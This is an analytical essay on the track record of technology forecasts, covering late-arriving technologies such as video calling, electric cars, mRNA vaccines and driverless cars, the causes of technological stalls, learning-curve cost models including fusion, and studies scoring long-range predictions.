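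Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program learned to play draughts, was one of the few founders of AI to review his own forecasts. In 1981 he assessed the predictions for 1984 that he had published in the early 1960s. He had been largely right that computers would become much smaller, cheaper and about 1,000 times as fast, and that businesses would depend on them. He had been wrong that every computer would by then learn from experience, that programming as he knew it would have disappeared and that telephones would translate conversations. He thought many of the missed predictions might have suited 2000 better. He had also expected computers to beat the world champions at draughts, chess and go by 1984. Programs took the draughts title in 1994, beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 and beat the top-ranked go player in 2017.

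## Which technologies arrived decades late, and what finally let them through?

A forecast can miss its date and still come true, as when a computer beat the world chess champion 30 years after Simon's deadline. Video calling, electric cars, messenger-RNA vaccines and driverless cars also reached the public decades after the first experiments or promises. Each was delayed until a complement became available, meaning a separate technology without which the product worked too poorly or cost too much to use.

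### Video calling

The American telephone company AT&T showed its Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and camera, at the New York World's Fair in 1964. That year it also opened public booths in three cities, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. In 1970 it began selling the service to offices and homes in Pittsburgh. Julius Molnar, a senior executive at AT&T's research laboratories, predicted in Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future* (1969) that before 2000 the Picturephone would replace existing means of communication and make many trips unnecessary.

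AT&T forecast 100,000 Picturephones by 1975 and a million by 1980. *When Media Are New*, a 2010 history of how people adopt new media, reports that AT&T also forecast two million by 1985, while Invention & Technology puts that forecast at three million by the mid-1980s. Pittsburgh had 33 sets after a year, enough for only 528 different pairs of users. According to BizTech (2017), it had five sets by July 1974, enough for ten pairs.

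The Picturephone's video needed about 300 times the bandwidth of a voice call. On one type of long-distance cable, Bell Labs planned to send two Picturephone calls over channels that could carry 600 voice calls. The service was unlikely to become cheap while each call used that much of the network.

AT&T spent $500 million on the Picturephone. In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager, concluded that it failed because most people had little need to see the person they were calling, and that technology and cost had little to do with it. When Noll polled his lecture audiences, some people wanted to see the other caller, very few wanted to be seen, and several would have paid extra to avoid video, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*.

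In *Prospects for video telephony*, Kraut and Fish (1995) replied that Noll had overstated the failure. They expected people at home to use video mainly for routine social calls. In a 1994 forecast archived by Elon University, the financial researcher Mark Stahlman predicted that video phones would become an everyday part of family life.

For another 15 years the evidence favoured Noll. AT&T's next videophone, which went on sale in 1992 for $1,500, sent at most ten frames a second over an ordinary line, and it also sold poorly. Digital telephone lines then solved much of the transmission problem, but sales hardly changed. By the mid-2000s anyone with broadband and a cheap webcam could make video calls for almost nothing. Yet *When Media Are New*, published in the same year that Apple added video calling to the iPhone, still rated the importance of videophones for general communication as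 "very low".

Besides bandwidth, callers needed friends who had a camera and screen. Smartphones supplied both to people who had bought them for other reasons, so most of the equipment was already in place when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Zoom's daily meeting participants rose from 10 million in December 2019 to over 300 million in April 2020, according to Engadget's *Zoom usage peaked at 300 million daily participants in April* (2020). These figures count someone who joined three meetings three times.

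In a 2025 survey for ACMA's *How we communicate* (2026), 61 percent of Australian adults said they had made a video call by app in the previous six months. Noll underestimated how much use people would have for video calls, but Molnar was also wrong to expect them to displace other ways of communicating. In a British poll by YouGov (2026), 24 percent of adults made video calls several times a week, compared with 50 percent for voice calls and 89 percent for messages. Almost three quarters said messaging had replaced at least some of their phone calls.

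### Electric cars

Around 1900, roughly a third of the cars on American roads were electric. They were quiet and didn't need to be started with a hand crank. Ford's cheap Model T went on sale in 1908, Cadillac introduced an electric starter for petrol engines in 1912, and by the mid-1930s electric cars had almost disappeared.

Governments tried more than once to revive electric cars. Congress funded research in 1976, after the first oil shock. In 1990 California ordered the largest carmakers to make 2 percent of their sales emission-free by 1998 and 10 percent by 2003, then withdrew the first target and weakened the second. General Motors built 1,117 EV1s in the late 1990s, leased them to drivers, and later took them back and crushed most of them.

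Batteries held back electric cars. A car that uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours per kilometre needs a 64-kilowatt-hour battery to drive 400 kilometres between charges. A lead-acid battery, the type in the first EV1s, stores about 0.035 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so the pack would weigh 1.8 tonnes, more than a typical car. A modern lithium-ion pack, at 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, weighs 320 kilograms. A lithium-ion pack with that capacity would still have cost more than $60,000 in 2010, but prices fell by about 90% over the next 15 years.

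Lithium-ion batteries first improved because of consumer electronics, not cars. Sony began selling them in 1991 for video cameras, and makers of laptops and phones paid for much of the early progress. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on thousands of cells of the size used in laptops.

Takeshi Uchiyamada, who had led the development of Toyota's Prius hybrid, said in 2012 that electric cars did not meet society's needs because of their range, cost and charging time. This fairly described most electric cars then on sale. Toyota dropped its plan to sell a small electric car widely, just as battery costs were falling fast.

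Global sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, passed 20 million in 2025, a quarter of all new cars, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Sales had grown by about 3.5 million in each of the previous five years, which implies about 3 million in 2020, or some 4 percent of the market. Because cars last a long time, only about 5 percent of those on the road are electric.

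The IEA expects 23 million electric cars to be sold in 2026, close to 30 percent of all car sales, and expects electric cars to make up about half of the market by 2035 (IEA, *Close to 30% of cars sold this year*, 2026). In China, plug-in and fuel-cell vehicles made up 64.3 percent of new sales in October (Global Times, *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market*, 2026). Petrol cars' share of new car sales worldwide fell from 73 percent in 2021 to 49 percent in the first half of 2026 (Lambert, *Gas cars fall below 50% of global new car sales*, 2026). Hybrids gained as much of that share as electric cars did, so many buyers who gave up pure petrol cars still drive a car with a combustion engine.

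### Messenger-RNA vaccines

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the part of a cell that makes proteins. An mRNA vaccine gives cells the instructions for one protein from a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. In 1990 researchers at the University of Wisconsin injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the protein it encoded. Three years later a French team used mRNA to provoke an immune response to influenza in mice.

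Most of the funding then went elsewhere. The drug company Merck tried to develop an mRNA influenza vaccine in the early 1990s but gave up because it was expensive and difficult to manufacture. In 1995, the University of Pennsylvania demoted Katalin Karikó, a biochemist who worked on mRNA, after she repeatedly failed to win grants. In 2005, she and her colleague Drew Weissman showed that altering one of the molecule's building blocks stopped the mRNA itself from triggering an immune reaction. They won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2023.

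That left the problem of delivery. Enzymes in the body quickly destroy bare RNA, which is also too large and too strongly charged to pass easily into a cell. A positively charged fat will bind RNA and protect it, but such fats are toxic. Chemists solved this with fats whose charge depends on acidity. For a typical one, the fraction of molecules carrying a charge is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(pH − 6.4))

Manufacturers mix the ingredients in acid at about pH 4, where over 99 percent of the ionizable fat molecules are charged and hold the RNA tightly. In blood, at pH 7.4, only 9 percent are charged. The cell swallows the particle into a small compartment that turns acidic, and at pH 5.5 the charged fraction rises to 89 percent. The fats then disrupt the compartment's wall, and some of the RNA escapes into the cell.

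Companies developed these particles mainly for a different kind of RNA drug, which switches genes off. American regulators approved the first such drug in August 2018. By then, the biotechnology company Moderna had reported that an mRNA influenza vaccine in similar particles produced antibodies in people. The missing part was therefore working in patients before COVID-19 appeared.

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna's vaccine entered its first volunteer about nine weeks later. In July Kenneth Frazier, Merck's chief executive, said that people who promised a vaccine by the end of the year were doing the public a grave disservice. He pointed out that the fastest vaccine development so far, for mumps, had taken about four years. Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 2 December, and the two companies made over three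 billion doses in 2021.

Frazier was using a base rate, as Kahneman recommends, but his reference class contained only vaccines made by older methods. Besides the change in delivery, governments paid for factories before the trials had finished, and the disease was so common that the trials produced results within months. Without the pandemic, the first mRNA vaccine would probably have come several years later.

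### Driverless cars

General Motors' Futurama exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair showed visitors the America of 1960, with cars on wide motorways kept a safe distance apart by automatic radio control. The motorways arrived roughly on time. In the 1950s engineers got cars to follow cables buried in the road, which removed the need for machine vision, but digging up every street to lay cable was impractical.

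A self-driving car on ordinary roads has to recognise the things around it and predict what they will do. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98 percent of a journey across the United States. A person had to steer for the other 50 miles or so, and a mistake by the car on any of them could have killed someone. In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best one covered about seven miles of a course of more than 140.

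That year the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving as an example of work that would be very hard to computerise. They doubted that anyone could write down all the rules a driver follows when turning across oncoming traffic. They were probably right about the rules, but neural networks learned to recognise objects from examples instead, which was also how they later avoided Dreyfus's objections. In 2005 five vehicles finished the Pentagon's next desert race.

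Progress in machine perception after 2012 persuaded companies that the rest would follow quickly.

| Forecaster | Made in | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people can try self-driving cars within five years | Invited passengers in 2017, with a human minder |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
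| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Missed |
| Ford | 2016 | A ride service using cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Missed |
| General Motors | 2017 | Robotaxis in large cities in 2019 | Missed |

In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint driverless-car company. The same month Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the industry had spent about $100 billion and made little progress. By then Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had been selling driverless rides to the public near Phoenix for two years, but on a very small scale.

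Waymo was giving about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The company's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That is a large difference, though the company chose the comparison. Americans as a whole drive 270 million miles roughly every 45 minutes, and average American drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, so the mileage is still too short to settle much about deaths.

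On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued on city streets. Driverless taxis have arrived in some cities, but they still can't reliably handle freeways, the kind of road where Futurama showed driverless cars.

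### Did the late arrivals give warning?

| Technology | Long wait | Missing complement | Spread afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video calling | 1964 to 2010 | Bandwidth, and a camera in every pocket | Zoom participants up thirtyfold in four months |
| Electric cars | Mid-1930s to 2010 | Light, cheap batteries | About 4 to 25 percent of new sales in five years |
| mRNA vaccines | 1990 to 2020 | A way to deliver the molecule | Three billion doses of one vaccine in its first full year |
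| Driverless cars | 1939 to 2020 | Machine perception | Weekly rides up at least fiftyfold in three and a half years |

These technologies took much less time to spread than to arrive, but the same pandemic greatly sped up the two quickest cases. Electric cars are probably a better guide to how fast a technology spreads without an emergency, and they will need decades to replace the cars already on the road.

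Anyone watching only the products would have had little warning. A skeptic in early 2010 could have cited more than 40 years of failed videophones and a century of disappointing electric cars. For mRNA vaccines, a skeptic could have estimated the odds with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for an event that has not yet happened. After n years without success, it gives a chance of 1 in n + 2 for the next year, which is about 3 percent for 2020 after 30 years. The rule also gives 24 percent for the ten years starting in 2020 (10 ÷ 41), so the past misses alone did not justify ruling out success.

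The complements gave more warning because their progress was measurable. Battery prices, internet speeds and error rates in image recognition had all been improving for years beforehand, mostly because other industries were driving the improvements for their own customers. But they also produced false alarms. Digital telephone lines seemed to have solved the videophone's problem in the early 1990s, and better machine perception convinced carmakers that they would have robotaxis by 2021. A forecaster who followed the complements would have known where to look, but could still have predicted a technology's arrival ten or twenty years too early.

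These four cases also can't show how often delayed technologies eventually arrive, because they were chosen from those that did. In 2009 the videophone and the flying car had similar records of missed predictions, but only video calling has since come into wide use.

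## Do technologies stall because of physics, cost, regulation or demand?

Video calling and electric cars spread once a technology each depended on became good enough. No new component has yet revived the supersonic airliner or made American reactors cheap. People usually blame such failures on physics, cost, regulation or weak demand. Forecasters need to know which cause was responsible because a better battery or a new law can end some stalls, but neither changes the minimum power a machine needs to hover.

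### How to tell the causes apart

A physical limit holds in every country, whatever its laws and budget. American, Soviet, European and Japanese researchers all struggled to keep heat in a fusion plasma, so no single government's decisions can explain the difficulty. But an unsolved problem can look like a physical limit. The power needed to hover with a given weight and rotor is a true limit, while poor plasma confinement was partly an unsolved problem, since German physicists found a way to improve it in 1982.

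If regulation is holding a technology back, the technology should do better where the rules are looser. This is true of genetically modified maize, which covers more than 90 percent of American maize fields but very few in the European Union, which has approved only one variety for growing. Supersonic flight fits the pattern badly, because the Soviet Union let its Tu-144 carry passengers over land, between Moscow and Alma-Ata, yet the service lasted only about seven months. The comparison is imperfect because the Tu-144 was also less reliable than Concorde.

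Aviation regulators often follow one another's standards, which makes countries harder to compare. The order of events can help, since a rule can't cause something that happened before it. Pan Am and TWA dropped Concorde before the American ban on overland flights, and buyers ignored the Airphibian after regulators had approved it.

If cost is the problem, the price stays high or rises as producers gain experience. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) contrasts solar panels, whose price fell by more than 25 percent each time installed capacity doubled, with French reactors, which became much more expensive per kilowatt over 20 years of building. This test doesn't work for molecular assemblers because they have never had a price.

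Weak demand leaves goods unsold, as happened with five Concordes. It is hard to separate from cost, because almost anything sells if it is cheap enough, but cases where the price fell to nearly nothing can help. British Airways and Air France got those five aircraft for token sums and still flew only a few routes, so the purchase price was not the main reason Concorde's market stayed small. Video calls are better evidence of weak demand. They were almost free by the mid-2000s and still unpopular, although many people's friends also lacked cameras.

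One cause can also act through another, as when a physical problem raises costs. Fusion neutrons damage metal, and a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that operators might have to replace the damaged parts so often that the plant would be uneconomic.

### Six cases compared

The table applies these tests to six technologies in this history. The physics column includes unsolved engineering, and "untested" means the technology never got far enough for anyone to find out.

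| Technology | Physics | Cost | Regulation | Weak demand | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Main | Secondary | Little | Little | Whether full funding would have produced a reactor by about 2000 |
| Flying cars | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary, mostly after the 1960s | Main | Hall blames regulation, lawsuits and the end of growth in energy use |
| Nuclear power | Little | Main | Secondary | Main | How much of the American cost increase came from safety rules |
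| Supersonic airliners | Secondary | Main | Secondary | Secondary | How much harm the oil shock and the overland ban did |
| Molecular assemblers | Main | Untested | Little | Untested | Whether the chemistry can work at all |
| 1960s AI | Main | Secondary | Little | Little | Whether researchers lacked computing power or better methods |

Physics is the main cause for the three technologies that never worked as promised, and cost or demand for the three that did work. This is partly automatic, because a technology has to work before its price or a lack of buyers can limit its adoption. Fusion may still run into cost and demand problems later. Interest in it is strong for now, and private fusion companies raised almost $4.5 billion in a year, 70 percent more than in the year before, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). But investment is weaker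 evidence of demand than orders from utilities would be.

Physics is only a secondary cause for flying cars because it made them a poor compromise but did not prevent them.

Regulation is not the main cause in any of the table's six cases, but six are too few to conclude that it rarely matters. Three of these technologies never got as far as a product that a regulator could approve. Regulation would probably be the main cause more often in a table of crops and medicines.

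### How production lowers cost

Some products become cheap quickly as factories make more of them, while others hardly do. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, described the usual pattern in 1936 after studying aircraft production. If C₁ is the cost of the first unit and x is the number of units made so far, Wright's law gives the cost of the latest one as

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

Each time x doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b), so a larger exponent b means a steeper fall. The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) writes as 1 − 2^(−b). A b of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20 percent, and 0.074 gives 5 percent.

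Small differences in the learning rate greatly change how much production must grow before cost halves. At a 20 percent learning rate, cost halves after about 3 doublings of cumulative production, a roughly ninefold increase. At 5 percent, it takes about 13.5 doublings, an increase of nearly 12,000 times.

Wright's law also explains how a promising product can get stuck. Its cost falls as more units are built, but too few people may buy it until the price drops. Moulton Taylor built six Aerocars but never got the 500 orders he needed for mass production. Assuming a 20 percent learning rate, the sixth Aerocar would have cost 56 percent as much as the first, and the 500th 14 percent.

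Forecasters should be careful about assuming that production caused these savings. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law on 51 products and technologies by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with the known costs. The law worked reasonably well, but so did a simpler rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. Production of most of the goods had grown at a fairly steady rate, so the two rules gave similar forecasts, and their success doesn't show whether making more units lowered the cost. Lower prices may also have increased production, because cheaper goods sell better.

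The Second World War offers a cleaner test of whether production lowers costs, because governments ordered weapons to fight the war, not because prices had fallen. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of that period which found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If that holds elsewhere, subsidising production will reduce a technology's cost much less than its learning curve suggests.

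### Small units and simple designs

A factory can produce millions of solar panels in the time it takes a construction company to finish one nuclear reactor. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) found in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* that small, cheap, repeatable technologies, which they call "granular", had higher learning rates and spread faster than large ones. Small units give engineers more chances to test a change and use what works in the next unit.

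*Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) compares the unit sizes and published learning rates of 41 technologies. Learning rates averaged 20 percent for technologies that use energy, such as appliances and vehicles, 14 percent for those that store it and 10 percent for those that supply it. The rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher for each tenfold reduction in unit size. On that trend, a one-kilowatt device would have a learning rate about nine points higher than a one-gigawatt power station.

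Unit size is still a poor guide to any one technology. It accounted for only 22 percent of the variation in Sweerts and colleagues' data and about a third in Wilson and colleagues' data. *Demand technologies show high learning rates*, a chart from the United Nations climate panel (IPCC), plots the same 41 technologies, so it isn't independent support. Wilson and colleagues also point out that cars, which are small compared with power stations, spread slowly because they needed new roads and changed how people lived. And some large machines, such as long-haul aircraft, have no small substitute.

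Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, attribute differences in learning rates to two other properties, design complexity and the need for customisation. In an interview for Roberts's *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Tobias Schmidt suggested judging complexity by how many other components have to change when an engineer replaces one with a better one. A phone with a larger battery needs no other changes if the voltage is the same, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart unless engineers redesign the rest of it.

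A mathematical model in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) links design complexity, roughly the number of parts that one change affects, to Wright's law. The law's exponent b equals 1 ÷ (d × γ), where d is the design complexity and γ is how hard it is to improve a single part. If γ is 1, the learning rate is 21 percent when each change affects 3 parts and 5 percent when each change affects 13.

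But simplicity alone doesn't make a product cheaper. Schmidt's example is the stone axe, which takes so few steps to make that there is little to improve. A solar panel is simple in design but takes hundreds of manufacturing steps, and most of the reduction in its cost came from improving those steps.

Customisation slows learning because lessons from one site may not apply at the next. The same solar panel works in India and Switzerland, but a plant that burns farm waste has to suit the local waste. Malhotra and Schmidt want countries to harmonise their safety and licensing rules for technologies such as nuclear power, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020). On this view, regulation can raise costs even where no country's rules are especially strict, because countries that each require a different reactor can't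 learn as much from one another's experience.

Large, customised projects also tend to exceed their budgets. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compared planned and actual costs for 11,011 projects. Average overruns were 1 percent for solar power, 12 percent for wind and 120 percent for nuclear power. A plausible reason, given in Flyvbjerg's *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021), is that workers at a solar or wind farm mostly assemble factory-made products, so little can go wrong on site. The 2026 comparison is weaker evidence that modularity itself reduces overruns, because it divides projects into modular and other types instead of measuring how modular each one is. Roads and pipelines also had small overruns.

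### How fast could fusion plants become cheaper?

A fusion plant is large, complex and, so far, different in every design. Most cost studies nevertheless assume that it will become cheaper quickly. Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter? A stochastic analysis of projected future fusion costs*, collected data from 56 studies published between 1975 and 2024. For plants that confine plasma with magnets, the average estimate was $12,592 per kilowatt for the first plant and $6,086 for the tenth, in 2018 dollars. Going from one plant to ten takes 3.32 doublings, so the studies imply a learning rate of

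1 − (6,086 ÷ 12,592)^(1 ÷ 3.32) ≈ 20 percent

Böhnlein and colleagues cite historical rates of 2 to 15 percent for ordinary nuclear reactors, and costs rose in some countries. This table starts from the same first plant and applies different rates.

| Learning rate | Cost of the tenth plant (dollars per kilowatt) | Plants needed to reach $6,086 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 6,000 | 10 |
| 15 percent | 7,300 | 22 |
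| 8 percent | 9,500 | About 420 |
| 5 percent | 10,600 | About 18,500 |

If costs fell by 8 percent each time the number of fusion plants doubled, companies would have to build about as many plants as there are fission reactors in the world today to achieve the cost reduction that the studies expect after ten plants.

Böhnlein and colleagues also calculated a learning rate of 30 percent for laser fusion, but it deserves less weight. None of the studies gave a cost for a first laser plant, so the team added about 30 percent to the figure for a magnetic plant. A higher assumed starting cost produces a higher learning rate.

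Researchers at ETH Zurich who surveyed experts also concluded that earlier work had been too optimistic. Their first author, Lingxi Tang, described "a large discrepancy" between past assumptions and a sensible range, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. Böhnlein and colleagues give that range as 8 to 20 percent, but others report 2 to 8 percent, which fits Tang's remark better.

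MIT Sloan is more hopeful, suggesting that once a first reactor succeeds, the industry might learn by doing as other energy industries have. Some parts of a plant could get cheaper this way. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies learning curves to repeatable items such as magnet modules, which a factory could make in large numbers. But the parts whose costs fall more slowly would limit the total saving. Suppose, with invented figures, that magnets make up 30 percent of the first plant's cost and have a learning rate of 20 percent, while everything else has a rate of 5 percent. The tenth plant would then cost about 27 percent less than the first, which is a learning rate of only 9 percent for the whole plant.

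### Do information technologies escape these causes?

Software seems to avoid most of these obstacles. A company can copy a program for almost nothing, send it to millions of users in a day and release a better version the next week, while a reactor builder may wait ten years to find out whether a design change worked.

Long-run data support the claim that information technology improves faster than energy technology. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) compared more than a century of data on storing, moving and transforming information and energy. Information technologies improved by 19 to 37 percent a year and energy technologies by 3 to 13 percent. At the slowest of these rates, performance over 30 years multiplies about 185 times for information technology and 2.4 times for energy technology. They attribute the gap to modularity. Engineers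 can improve the parts of an information system separately, while the parts of an engine have to handle the same power and heat together.

Singh and colleagues extended the comparison to 1,757 fields of technology and found that those improving fastest were mostly software. Their estimates run from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent for one kind of network software. They inferred the rates from how patents cite one another, because direct measurements existed for only about 30 fields, hardly any of them software. The extreme figures are therefore much less certain than Koh and Magee's.

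Being able to copy a technology cheaply helps only after someone has made a version worth copying. Researchers in 1965 could easily have copied a program that translated Russian well, but nobody knew how to write one. The Picturephone also carried information, but video calling still stalled for decades.

Software also becomes more expensive and harder to replicate when an organisation has to adapt it to its own work. The 5,360 information technology projects in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data went over budget by 73 percent on average, more than tunnels (36 percent) or railways (39 percent). Fewer than one in five exceeded their budget by more than half, so a minority with very large overruns accounts for much of that average.

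Every copy of a program also needs a processor to run on. Processors are small and standardised, which helps manufacturers learn quickly, but a factory for the most advanced ones costs well over $10 billion and takes years to build. Processors also reached a physical limit around 2005, when heat stopped manufacturers from raising clock speeds much further. Manufacturers responded by putting several processing cores on each chip. Performance kept improving, but programmers had to divide a program's work among the cores to benefit.

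Computing depends on electricity, and the power industry expands more slowly. Engineers keep reducing the energy that each calculation uses, but total consumption still rises if people run enough extra calculations. If the amount of computing doubles every year while the energy per calculation falls by 30 percent, electricity use grows by 40 percent a year, and more than fivefold in five years. Power companies can manage that while computers use a small share of a country's electricity, but not for long once the share is large. New power stations and transmission lines take years to finance, approve and build. Microsoft also has to wait for the owner of Three Mile Island to restart the reactor before it can get electricity from there.

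## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Researchers have scored whole lists of forecasts, including the successes, because a failure rate can't be calculated from famous disappointments such as the Picturephone alone. They report success rates from 3 to 89 percent. Much of that spread comes from how they chose and scored the forecasts.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

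In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his Hudson Institute colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate 100 technology forecasts from 1 to 5. Forecasts that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good, while a 3 meant "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 met that standard. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes got the best ratings. Those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

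This pass mark was strict. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed.

Albright also divided the list into nine fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50 percent. He suggested that computing and communication equipment was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

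Whether 45 percent is a bad score depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser (*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, 2016) takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. His best evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities of 17 to 83 percent, so each item on the main list should have had a probability above 83 percent.

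Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that most of the items were individually likely. But even if each item had only a 65 percent chance, they should have expected about 65 of the 100 to succeed. They were overconfident on either reading, though Albright's strict standard for counting a success probably makes the error look larger than it was.

The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same list, trying to be strict. He judged that 49 of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and that another 25 were close. Counting the near misses as correct would put Kahn and Wiener's score at 74 percent.

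### Several hundred forecasts at once

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered many more forecasters. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where Muehlhauser worked, selected 17 documents, mostly government and United Nations reports, partly for their analytical rigour. Mullins's team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology found 761 checkable forecasts in them, all with horizons of at least ten years. The team determined the outcomes of 435 and used 423 in its main analysis. About 30 percent concerned technology, and most of the rest concerned population, the economy or energy.

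The team counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 could occur between 1997 and 2003. Of the 423 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or 36 percent. The rate was 37 percent for technology, 31 percent for energy and under 20 percent for the economy. Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21 percent of the time.

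Mullins's results don't show that expert forecasts beat guessing, although Mullins concluded that every forecasting method did. Expert forecasts succeeded only 17 percent of the time. The statistical test checked whether a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that experts were worse doesn't prove they were better. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the low success rate may reflect that report rather than experts in general.

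Two other findings are weaker than they look. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did as well as ten-year forecasts, but the 30 percent rule allowed a 30-year forecast an error of nine years and a ten-year forecast only three. Mullins also found that forecasters were as likely to give a date too late as too early, but this comparison includes only the 236 events that had occurred. Among the expert forecasts, 19 events had occurred, on average about six years earlier than predicted, which makes the experts look too cautious, but the other 39 had not occurred.

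### Weapons for 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) report a much higher score. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The average score was 0.76.

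Forecasts about information were more accurate than forecasts about physical effects. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems together averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that fire directly at a visible target scored lowest, at 0.50.

An earlier study by Mullins's company found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded. Kott and Perconti set an easier test. They counted a technology as available if any advanced country had built and tested a complete system by 2020, even if no army had adopted it. They also didn't penalize a forecast if the technology arrived early, whereas Mullins's company counted a forecast as a failure if the event came much too early.

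Kott and Perconti also rewrote cautious statements as firm ones. If a source said a technology might be possible by 2020 given enough progress, they recorded that it would be available, so sources got full credit for some things they had only called possible. Both held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, and they concluded that such forecasts can help managers choose what research to fund. Their positions don't make the result wrong, but it would be useful to repeat the study with judges from outside the army.

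### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) defended a more casual kind of forecaster. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics answered that nobody can predict so far ahead. To test that objection, he examined predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions.

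Arb Research, a consultancy, searched about a third of the three men's non-fiction and hired contractors to help score the predictions it found. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left out ambiguous cases and near misses when he calculated his percentages, but the last column includes them.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | Right, as a share of all |
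|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky found Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two off the ground. Karnofsky thinks getting about half right is good for non-obvious predictions made with little effort.

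The programmer Dan Luu judged a different group, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, much more harshly. He marked the inventor Ray Kurzweil right on 4 of 59 predictions, or 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku on 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon on 10 percent. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, had mostly written too vaguely to score. Luu found that the weak forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about. People with deep knowledge of one industry did better, but he picked them from memory, so the comparison favours them.

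Luu accused Karnofsky of rounding up, in part by ignoring near misses. The last column of the table shows that this explains only a small part of the gap. If every ambiguous case counts as a miss, Heinlein still scores 28 percent, four times Kurzweil's score under Luu's marking.

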